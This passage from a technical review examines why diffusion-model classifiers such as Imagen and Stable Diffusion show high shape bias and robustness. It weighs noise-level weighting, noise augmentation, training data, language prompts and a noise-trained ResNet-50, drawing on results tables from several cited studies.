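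The cut-off is gradual. The best linear filter for removing noise keeps a fraction SNR/(1 + SNR) of each pattern, which is 80% at half the cut-off frequency, 50% at the cut-off and 20% at twice the cut-off. A neural network can do better because it has learned the shapes of objects and can restore an edge that a linear filter would lose.

Frequency is also only a rough guide to the difference between shape and texture. A sharp outline contains high frequencies, and the broad stripes of a zebra seen up close are a low-frequency texture. Jaini and colleagues themselves only ask whether the generators emphasise low frequencies while most textures are high-frequency.

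### The network still has to restore what the noise hides

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it, so the cut-off frequency rises and the broad layout appears before the detail. *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (Dieleman, 2024) describes this as approximate autoregression in frequency, because the model in effect predicts finer patterns from coarser ones. Rissanen and colleagues also observed this coarse-to-fine order, and built a model that explicitly blurs images instead of hiding their detail with noise.

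When a denoising network is used as a classifier, it receives the coarse part of the image and has to fill in the rest, including the texture, with the help of the prompt. It therefore cannot simply ignore texture. *Shaping Inductive Bias in Diffusion Models Through Frequency-Based Noise Control* (Jiralerspong, Earnshaw and colleagues, 2025) states that training pushes a denoising network to learn exactly the information that the noise erases, which is almost the opposite of how Jaini and colleagues state the principle. A discriminative network trained on noisy images does not have to restore what the noise erased, so noise may affect the two kinds of model differently.

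The two ideas are compatible if the network learns texture but the classification score depends little on it. One mathematical reason to expect this is that a network minimises squared error by predicting the average of all clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. If noise completely hides a zebra's stripes, the prompt "zebra" implies stripes but not their positions, and the average over all positions is an even grey. The prompt therefore reduces the error on the stripes no more than a prompt for a plain grey animal would.

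This would explain why the reconstructions lack texture even though the same models can draw it convincingly. Texture can raise a label's score only at lower noise levels, where the stripes are partly visible and the prompt helps the network recover them. Texture should therefore affect the classifier more when it weights those levels more heavily.

Jiralerspong and colleagues tested whether the frequency of the noise affects what a model learns. They overwrote the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 photographs, leaving useful information only in the low ones, and trained diffusion models with different mixtures of low- and high-frequency noise. Models trained with more low-frequency noise generally produced pictures closer to the real distribution. A 60:40 mixture of low- to high-frequency noise also beat standard noise on a collection of paintings, but not on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs.

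These experiments evaluated generated pictures, so they support the mechanism but not its effect on classification. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a type of noise that would allow a direct test. This noise matches the spectrum of the images, so all frequencies disappear at the same rate instead of the high frequencies disappearing first. If white noise causes the shape bias, a classifier built on a model trained with this noise should have less shape bias.

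### Which noise levels decide the label

High frequencies are visible only at low noise levels, so favouring those levels ought to help Imagen classify high-pass images, which contain only high frequencies. Jaini and colleagues thought that their exp(−7t) weighting of the image error favours low noise levels, but they suspected that this makes Imagen bad at high-pass images.

The weighting does not favour low noise in the way it appears to. At low noise nearly the whole image is visible, so the network's image error is tiny and needs a large weight to count at all. A fairer comparison uses the error in the estimated noise, which Imagen and Stable Diffusion were trained to minimise with equal weights. Since the noise error is α²/σ² times the image error, a weight of exp(−7t) on the image error equals a weight of exp(−7t) · σ²/α² on the noise error. The following table gives both weights for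 the cosine schedule, in which α = cos(πt/2) and σ = sin(πt/2).

| Noise level t | σ²/α² | Weight on the image error | Same weight on the noise error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.497 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.122 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 0.0074 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 | 39.9 | 0.0018 | 0.073 |

The weight on the noise error is almost flat for middle values of t, but it is six times as high at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1. Compared with the training loss, exp(−7t) therefore shifts the emphasis away from low noise, which is also how Clark and Jaini describe it. If the weighting does explain Imagen's trouble with high-frequency images, it probably does so by giving less weight to the noise levels at which their detail is visible.

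The cosine schedule is an assumption here. *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (Kingma and Gao, 2023) calls it broadly used, but neither Clark and Jaini nor Jaini and colleagues state which schedule they used during classification. The direction of the result does not depend on it. With the simpler schedule α = 1 − t and σ = t, the weights rise even more steeply, from 0.006 at t = 0.1 to 0.030 at t = 0.5 and 0.149 at t = 0.9. Clark and Jaini also give the function as exp(−6t) in their appendix, which would shift the emphasis further towards high noise.

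Clark and Jaini also tested two other weightings on Caltech101. With the weights of the true ELBO, Imagen's accuracy was 62.0%, about halfway between its results with equal weights on the noise error and with the hand-made curve. Weights fitted to labelled images gave 70.2%. Stable Diffusion was much less sensitive to the weighting, with accuracies between 71.4% and 73.1% across all four. They suspect this is because Imagen denoises pixels and Stable Diffusion denoises latents.

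Sudakov and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They used DiT-XL, a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet with class labels, and SiT-XL, a similar transformer trained by flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. Both models work on latents.

| Weight on the noise error | DiT-XL accuracy | SiT-XL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.751 | 0.685 |
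| Constant up to a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, lower for cleaner images | 0.742 | 0.682 |
| True ELBO | 0.663 | 0.632 |
| Flow-matching weights | 0.179 | 0.576 |
| σ²/α² | 0.126 | 0.373 |

The second row shows that reducing the influence of the cleanest images lowers DiT-XL's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the noise levels that reveal the most detail evidently contribute little. But emphasising high noise too much greatly reduces accuracy. Weighting the noise error by σ²/α², which is the same as counting all image errors equally, leaves DiT-XL with 12.6%. Under a cosine schedule, this weighting counts t = 0.9 forty times as heavily as t = 0.5, whereas exp(−7t) counts it only about 2.4 times as heavily. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that single noise levels work best near the middle of the range.

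In both comparisons, another score classifies better than the likelihood bound. This is some evidence against the view that diffusion classifiers work well because they estimate p(x|y), since the theoretically justified estimate lowers DiT-XL's accuracy by nearly nine points. Sudakov and colleagues suggest that models classify best under the objective they trained on, which for DiT-XL means constant weights. This can't fully explain the results, because Imagen also trained with constant weights, and they gave it the lowest accuracy of the four weightings. The bound may also do worse because the gap between it and the true likelihood is uneven.

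Clark and Jaini compared weightings of the noise levels by accuracy on ordinary photographs, as did Sudakov and colleagues. Repeating the comparison on cue-conflict images would test the denoising explanation directly and require no new training. If the explanation is right, shape bias should fall as the low noise levels gain weight.

### Noise augmentation inside the objective

Noise augmentation normally means adding random noise to training images so that a network learns to cope with it. Kingma and Gao proved that some diffusion objectives already include it. Diffusion objectives give each noise level a weight w, defined here relative to the ELBO, so that w = 1 at every level gives the ELBO. If w never falls as the noise increases, minimising the weighted loss is equivalent to maximising the ELBO on noisy copies of the images.

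A simplified version with three noise levels shows why. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the denoising errors at low, medium and high noise, each already multiplied by its ELBO weight. Leaving out constants, the negative ELBO of a clean image is e₁ + e₂ + e₃. If the image already contains low noise, the model no longer has to account for the first step, so the negative ELBO is e₂ + e₃. If it contains medium noise, only e₃ remains. Now suppose that an objective uses the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 1:

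0.2e₁ + 0.5e₂ + e₃ = 0.2(e₁ + e₂ + e₃) + 0.3(e₂ + e₃) + 0.5e₃

The right-hand side is the average negative ELBO for a training set in which 20% of the images are clean, 30% have low noise and 50% have medium noise. Kingma and Gao's proof uses integration by parts to do the same for a continuous range of noise levels. If the weight fell at any point, one of the shares would be negative, so no such training set could exist. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) also derives this result and discusses extending it to weights that rise and fall.

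The same algebra applies when the weighted error is the classification score. With the weights above, the classifier picks the label that best accounts for a set of mostly noisy copies of the test image. The model learns the distribution of noisy images, so modelling the image distribution and training with noise are not separate explanations for robustness.

Kingma and Gao show that flow matching meets the condition, but that the popular noise-prediction loss with a cosine schedule does not, because its weight relative to the ELBO is highest where image and noise are equally strong and falls on both sides. When they replaced this weighting with ones that rise with the noise, the generated pictures generally improved. Image quality is therefore a reason, apart from classification, to choose an objective with built-in noise augmentation.

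Clark and Jaini wrote that the theorem covers exp(−7t) because that function is monotonic. However, the theorem requires the weight relative to the ELBO to be monotonic, which depends on the schedule. With a cosine schedule, this relative weight (set to 1 at t = 0.5) rises from 0.13 at t = 0.1 but then falls to 0.75 at t = 0.9, so the theorem does not strictly apply. With α = 1 − t and σ = t, the relative weight rises throughout, so the theorem applies.

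The theorem does not show how much the noise contributes to robustness, because even the plain ELBO, which counts as having no augmentation, trains the network to denoise at every noise level. Kingma and Gao point out that researchers could train other likelihood-based models, such as autoregressive transformers, on the same noisy objective. Comparing such a model with one trained on clean images would show what noise adds to a generative classifier that does not work by denoising.

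### Blur, high-pass images and texture

If denoising makes a classifier depend on low frequencies, the classifier should do well on blurred images but badly on high-pass images and on tasks where texture determines the label.

The results on blurred images fit this explanation well. Jaini and colleagues found that generative classifiers differed from other models more clearly on blurred images than on most of the other datasets, and that Imagen did as well on them as people. Across all the models they tested, accuracy on blurred images and shape bias had a correlation of 0.59, so one accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Most of those models were discriminative, so the correlation is better evidence about image classifiers in general than about diffusion. Jaini and colleagues note that it does not establish a cause, so they trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images, which raised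 its shape bias.

A network can also tolerate blur without using shape. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, trained discriminative networks on images such as tissue samples, textiles and types of ground, where no object outline gives away the label. The networks lost little accuracy under mild blur, but fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, reduced it drastically. They based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry information such as shading and camera effects, although higher frequencies predicted the labels better. Removing the lowest frequencies from the training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images. A bias towards low frequencies can therefore lead a network to rely on a shortcut instead of using shape as humans do.

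On high-pass images, Imagen did much worse than people, as the denoising explanation predicts, while Stable Diffusion and Parti did better than Imagen. Parti's result also fits the explanation because Parti adds no noise, but its high shape bias shows that a model can prefer shape without denoising. Stable Diffusion adds noise to latents in which each position represents a block of 8 × 8 pixels. The 1/f² law describes pixels and may not hold for latents, so the frequency argument applies most directly to Imagen.

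However, Imagen's results may have a simpler explanation. Imagen receives images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, which can hold at most 32 cycles in each direction. Shrinking removes all finer detail before any noise is added, and that alone could make a classifier tolerant of blur and poor at high-pass images. Testing discriminative models on the same small images would help to separate the effects of resolution and noise. Clark and Jaini did this with CLIP on several ordinary benchmarks, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.1% to 63.4%. For the cue-conflict images, however, they report only one CLIP result.

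Gaussian noise in test images can hurt a diffusion classifier more than a discriminative one, even though the diffusion model was trained on such noise. In Sudakov and colleagues' tests, adding Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs reduced the accuracy of a diffusion transformer from 77.1% to 46.7%, and that of a discriminative transformer of similar size from 80.3% to 62.0%. A likely reason is that noise already present in a test image counts as part of the picture, so the diffusion model has to reconstruct it. The model is trained to remove noise of a known strength that the classifier has added.

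The prediction about texture has the least support. Clark and Jaini tested three models on DTD, a set of photographs labelled by their texture. Stable Diffusion scored 44.6%, Imagen 37.3% and CLIP 36.0%, so the diffusion classifiers were no worse than CLIP. DTD was the only one of eight datasets in its group on which Stable Diffusion beat Imagen, perhaps because Imagen lost some texture information to small images or pixel noise. But Clark and Jaini list all eight as low-resolution datasets, so much of the fine texture may have been missing for every model.

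Tissue images provide a stronger test because the label depends on fine structure throughout the image. On Camelyon17, Sudakov and colleagues' diffusion transformers reached 99.2% and 99.5% on images from the training hospitals, compared with 94.6% and 95.4% for discriminative transformers with standard training. Li, Kumar and Pathak had also found that their diffusion classifier did better there than a ResNet. Denoising therefore does not prevent a classifier from using texture when the label depends on it, although all of these diffusion models worked on latents, and pixel-based models like Imagen may be different.

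## The case that training data and language give robustness

A simpler explanation is that generative classifiers are robust because they were trained on more images, and more varied ones. Imagen and Stable Diffusion were trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, including drawings, paintings and logos from the web, while a standard ResNet-50 was trained on about a million images, nearly all of them photographs. If the data explain the robustness, a discriminative model trained on similar data should classify sketches and silhouettes just as well.

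Language may be a separate cause of robustness. The generators learned from captions, use a text encoder and classify with prompts, while a ResNet-50 does none of these things.

Most of the evidence comes from discriminative models and CLIP. They cost much less to train than a text-to-image generator, so researchers can retrain them on different data and keep everything else the same.

### Diverse data and natural distribution shifts

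Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They distinguished synthetic shifts, which alter existing images with effects such as noise or blur, from natural shifts, which consist of unaltered images from a new source. One natural shift is ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set.

Of the 204 models, 86 used a method intended to improve robustness and 30 had much more training data than ImageNet provides. Most of the robustness methods gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. Only more diverse training data helped on several of these shifts, but the gains were small and uneven. In the best case, a network trained with 300 million additional images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images gained nothing.

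Robustness does not seem to come from the amount of data. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. They caution that size might still matter for datasets much larger than ImageNet.

The gains are far larger on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. Extra data gave up to 29.1 points of effective robustness there. But an adversarially trained network, which was trained on images altered to cause errors, gained 22.7 points without extra data, so extra data is not the only way to improve robustness to renditions.

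### Why CLIP is robust

ImageNet models typically lose 12 points on ImageNetV2, whereas CLIP loses 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tests five possible reasons for this difference: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the prompts, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each image with its own caption rather than another image's. It uses the subset experiments to rule out the number of images.

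To test whether captions improve robustness, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained a CLIP model on the photographs with this text, and the same image network on the photographs with ordinary labels. Both models fell on roughly the same trend line, so the text added no effective robustness. When they started from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, accuracy rose but effective robustness did not.

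The second experiment removed almost all the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of 15 million captioned Flickr images known to make CLIP robust. Fang and colleagues started with a network that had learned from the images alone, by recognising altered copies of the same picture. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category, keeping only that name as the label. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average across the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's and higher than that of models trained on ImageNet.

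Contrastive losses without text also gave little or no effective robustness when the training images came from ImageNet. Fang and colleagues concluded that the kind of training images explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. They think language helps indirectly, because captions make it possible to train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

### Which images make the difference

Later work has looked for the part of the training data responsible for robustness. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined LAION-200M, a deduplicated web collection. They labelled 19,000 of its images by hand and used most of these labels to train a classifier that separates natural images from renditions. By a cautious estimate, at least 7.9% of the collection, or 16 million images, are renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet, or about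 5,000 images.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images from the collection. It did noticeably worse on renditions than CLIP models trained on the usual mixture. They conclude that much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to drawings and paintings comes from having seen such images in training. An earlier study had removed only the training images that closely resembled test images, and found that CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions.

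This finding may also help explain shape bias. Mayilvahanan and colleagues classed an image as natural if it preserved fine texture and as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified. Texture is of little use for matching millions of flat-textured pictures with their captions, so training on renditions may lead a model to rely more on shape. Comparing the shape bias of CLIP models trained with and without renditions would test this.

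A model can also get better at classifying sketches without training on any. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on similarly sized, controlled mixtures of photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. The table gives each model's accuracy on the same set of sketches.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
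|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and every other style except sketches | 30.1 |
| All styles, including sketches of other tested categories | 28.1 |
| All styles, including sketches of the categories shown in the test images | 44.3 |

Adding other styles raised accuracy by 10.6 points, more than two fifths of the gap between the first and last rows. Diversity therefore brings some generalisation, although direct exposure brings more. The benefit also depends on the style. No mixture helped CLIP generalise to quick doodles, and its internal representations of them had little in common with those of the other styles.

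Kempf and colleagues partly disagree with Fang and colleagues about language. They repeated the experiments with ordinary supervised classifiers, which also became more robust as the training images became more diverse. But CLIP was consistently better. This suggests that how a model learns from diverse images also matters, although the comparison does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the contrastive loss.

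### From CLIP to the generators

These results do not apply directly to the benchmark Jaini and colleagues used to test the generators, because most of its datasets consist of artificially degraded photographs, which are synthetic shifts. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to a broad set of image corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24), so an explanation that holds for natural shifts may fail for synthetic ones.

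Jaini and colleagues' full ranking allows a more direct check, because it includes discriminative models trained on very different amounts of data.

| Model | Training images | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 0.559 |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M version | 14 million | 0.654 |
| ResNet-50, SWSL version | 940 million | 0.677 |
| ResNeXt-101, SWSL version | 940 million | 0.698 |
| Stable Diffusion | web-scale | 0.689 |
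| Imagen | about 860 million | 0.706 |
| ResNet-50, four times as wide, SimCLR version | about 1 million | 0.677 |

ResNeXt-101, a discriminative convolutional network trained on 940 million images, falls between Stable Diffusion and Imagen in accuracy. The two diffusion classifiers are therefore about as accurate as one would expect from the amount of data they were trained on. However, ResNeXt-101 makes less human-like mistakes, with an error consistency of 0.237, compared with 0.264 for Stable Diffusion and 0.309 for Imagen.

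The models in the table differ in training method as well as data, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The SimCLR network matches the SWSL version of ResNet-50 with far fewer images because it is wider and was first trained without labels. Parti was trained on captioned web images but scores only 0.58, so that kind of data does not guarantee high accuracy.

The three versions of ViT-22B are another reason for caution. They all started from the same network, trained on 4 billion images, and differ in the image size used for the final training on ImageNet. Their OOD accuracy was 0.837 at 224 pixels, 0.798 at 384 and 0.639 at 560. Changing the image size moved accuracy by about 20 points, more than the difference between ResNet-50 trained on 1 million images and on 940 million.

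### Does web-scale data produce shape bias?

ViT-22B is the best evidence that training data can give robustness. Dehghani and colleagues measured a shape bias of 87% for the 384-pixel version, at a time when most vision models scored 20% to 30%. The network learned from labelled images, without a text encoder or a generative objective. However, it is much larger than the models it outscored, so the result does not isolate the effect of data.

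CLIP provides a cleaner test because OpenAI trained several image networks on the same 400 million captioned images. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* reports a shape bias of about 60% for the ViT-L/14 version, a vision transformer, but only 20% to 21% for the ResNet-50 version. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 22.3%, so training on far more images, with captions, did not increase this network's shape bias.

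Web data and captions are therefore not enough to produce a high shape bias. They may work only with certain networks, such as large vision transformers. This is a problem for the data explanation because the image networks of Imagen and Stable Diffusion are largely convolutional, like ResNet-50, and still have shape biases of 99% and 93%.

The last stage of training can also affect shape bias. Fine-tuning on ImageNet cut the shape bias of a CLIP vision transformer from 59.8% to 32.1%. All 52 models in Jaini and colleagues' main comparison group had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, while the generators had no final ImageNet stage. Some of the gap in shape bias may therefore exist because ImageNet training lowered it in the discriminative models, rather than because of an advantage in the generators. ViT-22B kept a high shape bias after a final stage of ImageNet training, so the effect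 varies between networks.

*VFA* (2024) found a similar pattern in the range of spatial frequencies that networks use to recognise objects. People rely on a band about one octave wide, so its highest frequency is about twice its lowest. Networks use wider bands, but these narrowed towards the human width as models and training sets grew. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories widened them again.

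Networks can also become shape-based without web-scale data. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) achieved this with training sets of only 0.28 to 1.5 million images by imitating how human vision develops. The order and quality of the images can evidently have the same effect as a larger dataset.

### The same weights with different prompts

CLIP classifies an image by turning the image and each prompt into vectors and choosing the prompt whose vector is closest to the image's. When each category has 80 prompts, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a drawing of a dog", CLIP first averages the vectors within each category. The image network runs the same computation whether a category has one prompt or 80.

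In Jaini and colleagues' tests, CLIP's shape bias fell from 80% with one prompt to 57% with 80 prompts, while its OOD accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.71. Shape bias is therefore a property of the whole classifier, including the text it compares with the image.

This complicates the comparison with the generators, which all used a single prompt. Imagen has 42 points more shape bias than CLIP with 80 prompts, and the same accuracy. It has only 19 points more shape bias than CLIP with one prompt, but its accuracy is 16 points higher. Testing the generators with 80 prompts would show which comparison is fairer.

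The size of the prompt effect is uncertain. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* measured 61.0% for CLIP ViT-L/14 with 80 prompts, 60.2% with "a photo of a …" and 60.2% with the bare category name. The disagreement with Jaini and colleagues may come from their single prompt, "A bad photo of a …". They may also have used a different model, since they describe theirs as ViT-L/14 in the text but list it as ViT-B in their result tables.

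Prompts do not seem to explain CLIP's effective robustness. Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred experiments with different templates, synonyms and random words around the category name. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect, because random guesses are no less accurate on shifted images.

### Telling a model to look at shape

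Vision-language models can follow instructions about what to look at. They connect an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a large language model that answers questions about the picture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* tested a range of these models on cue-conflict images. Their average shape bias was 61.6% with a neutral multiple-choice question, close to that of CLIP's vision transformer.

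The researchers then asked for the "primary shape" or the "primary texture" in the image, and had another language model search for more effective wordings. Changing only the prompt moved shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little change in accuracy. Steering towards texture worked better than steering towards shape, and neutral prompts often gave results similar to those from prompts that asked for shape. People's shape bias also fell, from 96% to about 70%, when experimenters told them to name the texture and ignore the shape.

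For this to work, the image encoder must pass on both shape and texture, and the language model then bases its answer on one of them. It usually did so with near certainty, and its size made no consistent difference. Language can therefore change which cue decides the answer. But prompting only moved scores within a 23-point range, with a maximum of 72%, so the wording of a prompt is unlikely to account for scores of 92% to 99%.

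### Models that generate captions

Jaini and colleagues also tested two CapPa models, which were trained on 9 billion image–text pairs to caption images. To classify an image, they compared the probability each model assigned to the sentence "A bad photo of a …" when completed with each category. Both models had a higher shape bias than most discriminative models, but a lower shape bias than the three text-to-image generators.

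Jaini and colleagues suggest that generative modelling may help in general, while the objective and the data determine how much. But CapPa's relatively high shape bias can also be read as support for an explanation based on data or language. CapPa generates text by modelling the probability of a caption given an image, the same direction as p(y|x). It doesn't have to model the image itself, so its shape bias cannot come from modelling whole images.

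That explanation does not easily account for the remaining gap between CapPa and the generators. CapPa was trained on about ten times as many image–text pairs as Imagen but showed less shape bias. The networks differ, and the content of the two datasets may too, so the comparison does not show what causes the gap.

### Two classifiers with the same text encoder

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* compares Stable Diffusion 2, used as a diffusion classifier, with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, an open version of CLIP. Stable Diffusion 2 uses OpenCLIP's text encoder, so the comparison holds the text encoder constant. The tests cover three kinds of mistake.

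The first is attaching a property to the wrong object. The researchers showed a strawberry beside a banana, for instance, and compared prompts such as "a red strawberry and another object" and "a yellow strawberry and another object". A model that merely notices strawberry and yellow in the picture may choose the second. The researchers summarised the results with an existing measure called concept association bias (CAB):

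CAB = (misbinding rate − correct rate + 1) / 2

The misbinding rate is the share of images for which the model picks the other object's property. CAB is 1 if the model always picks that property, 0 if it is always right and 0.5 if the misbinding rate equals the accuracy.

| Property | Correct (%): diffusion | Correct (%): OpenCLIP | Misbound (%): diffusion | Misbound (%): OpenCLIP | CAB: diffusion | CAB: OpenCLIP |
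|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural colour | 21.2 | 11.2 | 64.0 | 86.7 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Unnatural colour | 61.5 | 61.9 | 33.9 | 36.1 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Characteristic part | 11.2 | 9.5 | 16.0 | 60.2 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Material | 7.9 | 25.9 | 15.6 | 44.5 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Shape | 55.4 | 38.2 | 44.6 | 61.9 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Size | 53.3 | 33.8 | 46.7 | 66.2 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Temperature | 48.7 | 25.8 | 51.3 | 74.2 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

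The diffusion classifier has a lower CAB in every row, which the researchers interpret as better binding. The accuracies support this only in part, because the diffusion classifier misbinds less but rarely binds well. On material, OpenCLIP is right more than three times as often, and the diffusion classifier has a lower CAB because most of its answers name neither object's material. For shape, size and temperature, accuracy and CAB add up to 100%, which suggests a choice between two answers. If so, the diffusion classifier is close to guessing on these properties, while OpenCLIP is systematically wrong.

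The second test uses ComCo, a set of artificial scenes with two to five objects, one of them clearly larger than the rest. Suppose an image shows a large dog and a small ball. In the easy condition, the correct caption names the dog first and the wrong caption replaces the dog. In the hard condition, the correct caption names the dog last and the wrong caption replaces the ball.

| Classifier | Easy condition (%) | Hard condition (%) | Difference |
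|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 95.3 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 99.7 | 76.8 | 22.9 |

Guessing gives 50%, so the diffusion classifier is not far above chance in the hard condition. The conditions change both the size of the replaced object and the word order, so accuracy alone cannot separate their effects. The researchers therefore measured where the denoising errors occurred. The largest object accounted for nearly the same share of the error whether the caption named it first or last, so they concluded that size drives the result rather than word order. Because the score adds up errors over the whole image, small fluctuations across a large dog can outweigh a real mismatch at the ball.

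The third test uses 20 categories from ImageNet-B, the benchmark with altered backgrounds. In the following table, an image generator made the "matching" backgrounds using the category name as a prompt, and the "described" backgrounds using an automatic caption of the image.

| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 (%) | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4 | 97.5 |
| Matching | 97.0 | 99.6 |
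| Described | 85.0 | 94.5 |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8 | 92.0 |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4 | 90.1 |
| None | 81.3 | 97.1 |

With conflicting backgrounds, the diffusion classifier loses 14.7 and 19.0 points, while OpenCLIP loses 5.5 and 7.4. The paper's text gives OpenCLIP's drop as about 2 points, which contradicts its results. Even in those results, the diffusion classifier loses more than twice as much as OpenCLIP. Removing the background lowers the diffusion classifier's score by 10 points and hardly affects OpenCLIP's. A matching background raises the diffusion classifier's score by more than 5 points, so it does use the background as evidence for the label.

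The researchers repeated part of the study with Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture and training objective. It was a much weaker classifier, with 42.1% accuracy on the original backgrounds, but it had the same problems. Accuracy fell to 26.7% with conflicting textures, and on ComCo it fell from 75.6% in the easy condition to 48.2% in the hard one.

As with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CLIP, the text encoder that Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenCLIP share cannot by itself explain why they behave so differently. Their image networks, objectives and training images differ, and so does the way they use the encoder. OpenCLIP reduces a prompt to a single vector, while Stable Diffusion 2 keeps a vector for each word or part of a word, and every region of the image can use these vectors. OpenCLIP's image network was trained together with the encoder, whereas Stable Diffusion 2 was trained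 using an encoder that had already been trained.

The study shows that a generator trained on web-scale data with a strong text encoder can be less robust to background changes than a contrastive model, so neither data nor language makes diffusion classifiers robust in every way. It did not measure shape bias.

### A test without language

The most direct way to test whether language causes shape bias is to measure shape bias in a model that takes no language input. Class-conditional diffusion models, such as the DiT-XL model that Sudakov and colleagues used, have no text encoder and receive a category number instead of a prompt. No one appears to have published a shape-bias measurement for such a model.

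The experiment would need no new training, because DiT-XL was trained on ImageNet and the 16 cue-conflict categories are groups of ImageNet categories. Classifying all 1,280 cue-conflict images would take about two weeks on one graphics card, at the 1,000 seconds per image that Li and colleagues needed for ImageNet. A shape bias above 90% would show that a diffusion classifier can prefer shape without a text encoder or web-scale training of its main network, although DiT-XL's pretrained autoencoder would still bring in some outside data. A score near ResNet-50's 22% would make data and language much more likely causes.

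## Does noise give an ordinary classifier the same shape bias?

If noise makes diffusion classifiers prefer shape, an ordinary discriminative classifier should develop the same preference when given noisy images. This is easy to test on a network with no generative objective, no text encoder and no training images beyond ImageNet, which rules out all three as causes. Jaini and colleagues ran the test on a ResNet-50, and the result is their main evidence that denoising explains the shape bias of Imagen and Stable Diffusion.

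### The noise-trained ResNet-50

The network learned to predict the usual 1,000 labels from the usual ImageNet photographs. The one new step came after random cropping and flipping. For each photograph x, the program drew a random number u between 0 and 1 and computed

x_noisy = √u · x + √(1 − u) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every pixel. In the notation of diffusion models, α = √u and σ = √(1 − u). Without the square root, α would be smaller on average and the noise heavier. Jaini and colleagues used it so that most images would keep some recognisable content.

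The noise is still very heavy. The pixel values run from 0 to 1, and in a typical photograph their standard deviation is about 0.25. At the median draw, u = 0.5, both factors are 0.71. The image then varies by about 0.18 and the noise by 0.71, four times as much. For other values of u, the ratio of noise to image is

4 · √((1 − u)/u)

The noise is weaker than the image only when u is above 16/17, which happens for about 6% of the training images. For a tenth of all training images, the noise is more than twelve times as strong as the image.

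A network can still learn from the broad patterns that survive the noise. Averaging over blocks of 8 × 8 pixels cuts the median noise from 0.71 to 0.09, which is about half the contrast of the image. The image therefore remains legible at a resolution of roughly 28 × 28 blocks. The same formula would obscure less of the image in most diffusion models, because they scale pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles the image's contrast relative to the noise.

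Because the task is so much harder, Jaini and colleagues trained for 300 epochs instead of the standard 90. They did not tune any settings to raise the shape bias. They tested the network on clean images and on images with the same kind of noise:

| Classifier | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Trained with noise, tested without | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
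| Trained and tested with noise | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Imagen, for comparison | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |

Adding noise in training raises the standard network's shape bias from 21% to 57%, which closes a little under half of the gap to Imagen. This gain must come from what the network learned, because the test images are the same. Adding noise in both training and testing closes about three quarters of the gap, but the further gain could also come from the test noise, which hides the texture in the cue-conflict images. Jaini and colleagues did not report a standard ResNet-50's shape bias on noisy test images, which would show how much test noise raises shape bias by itself.

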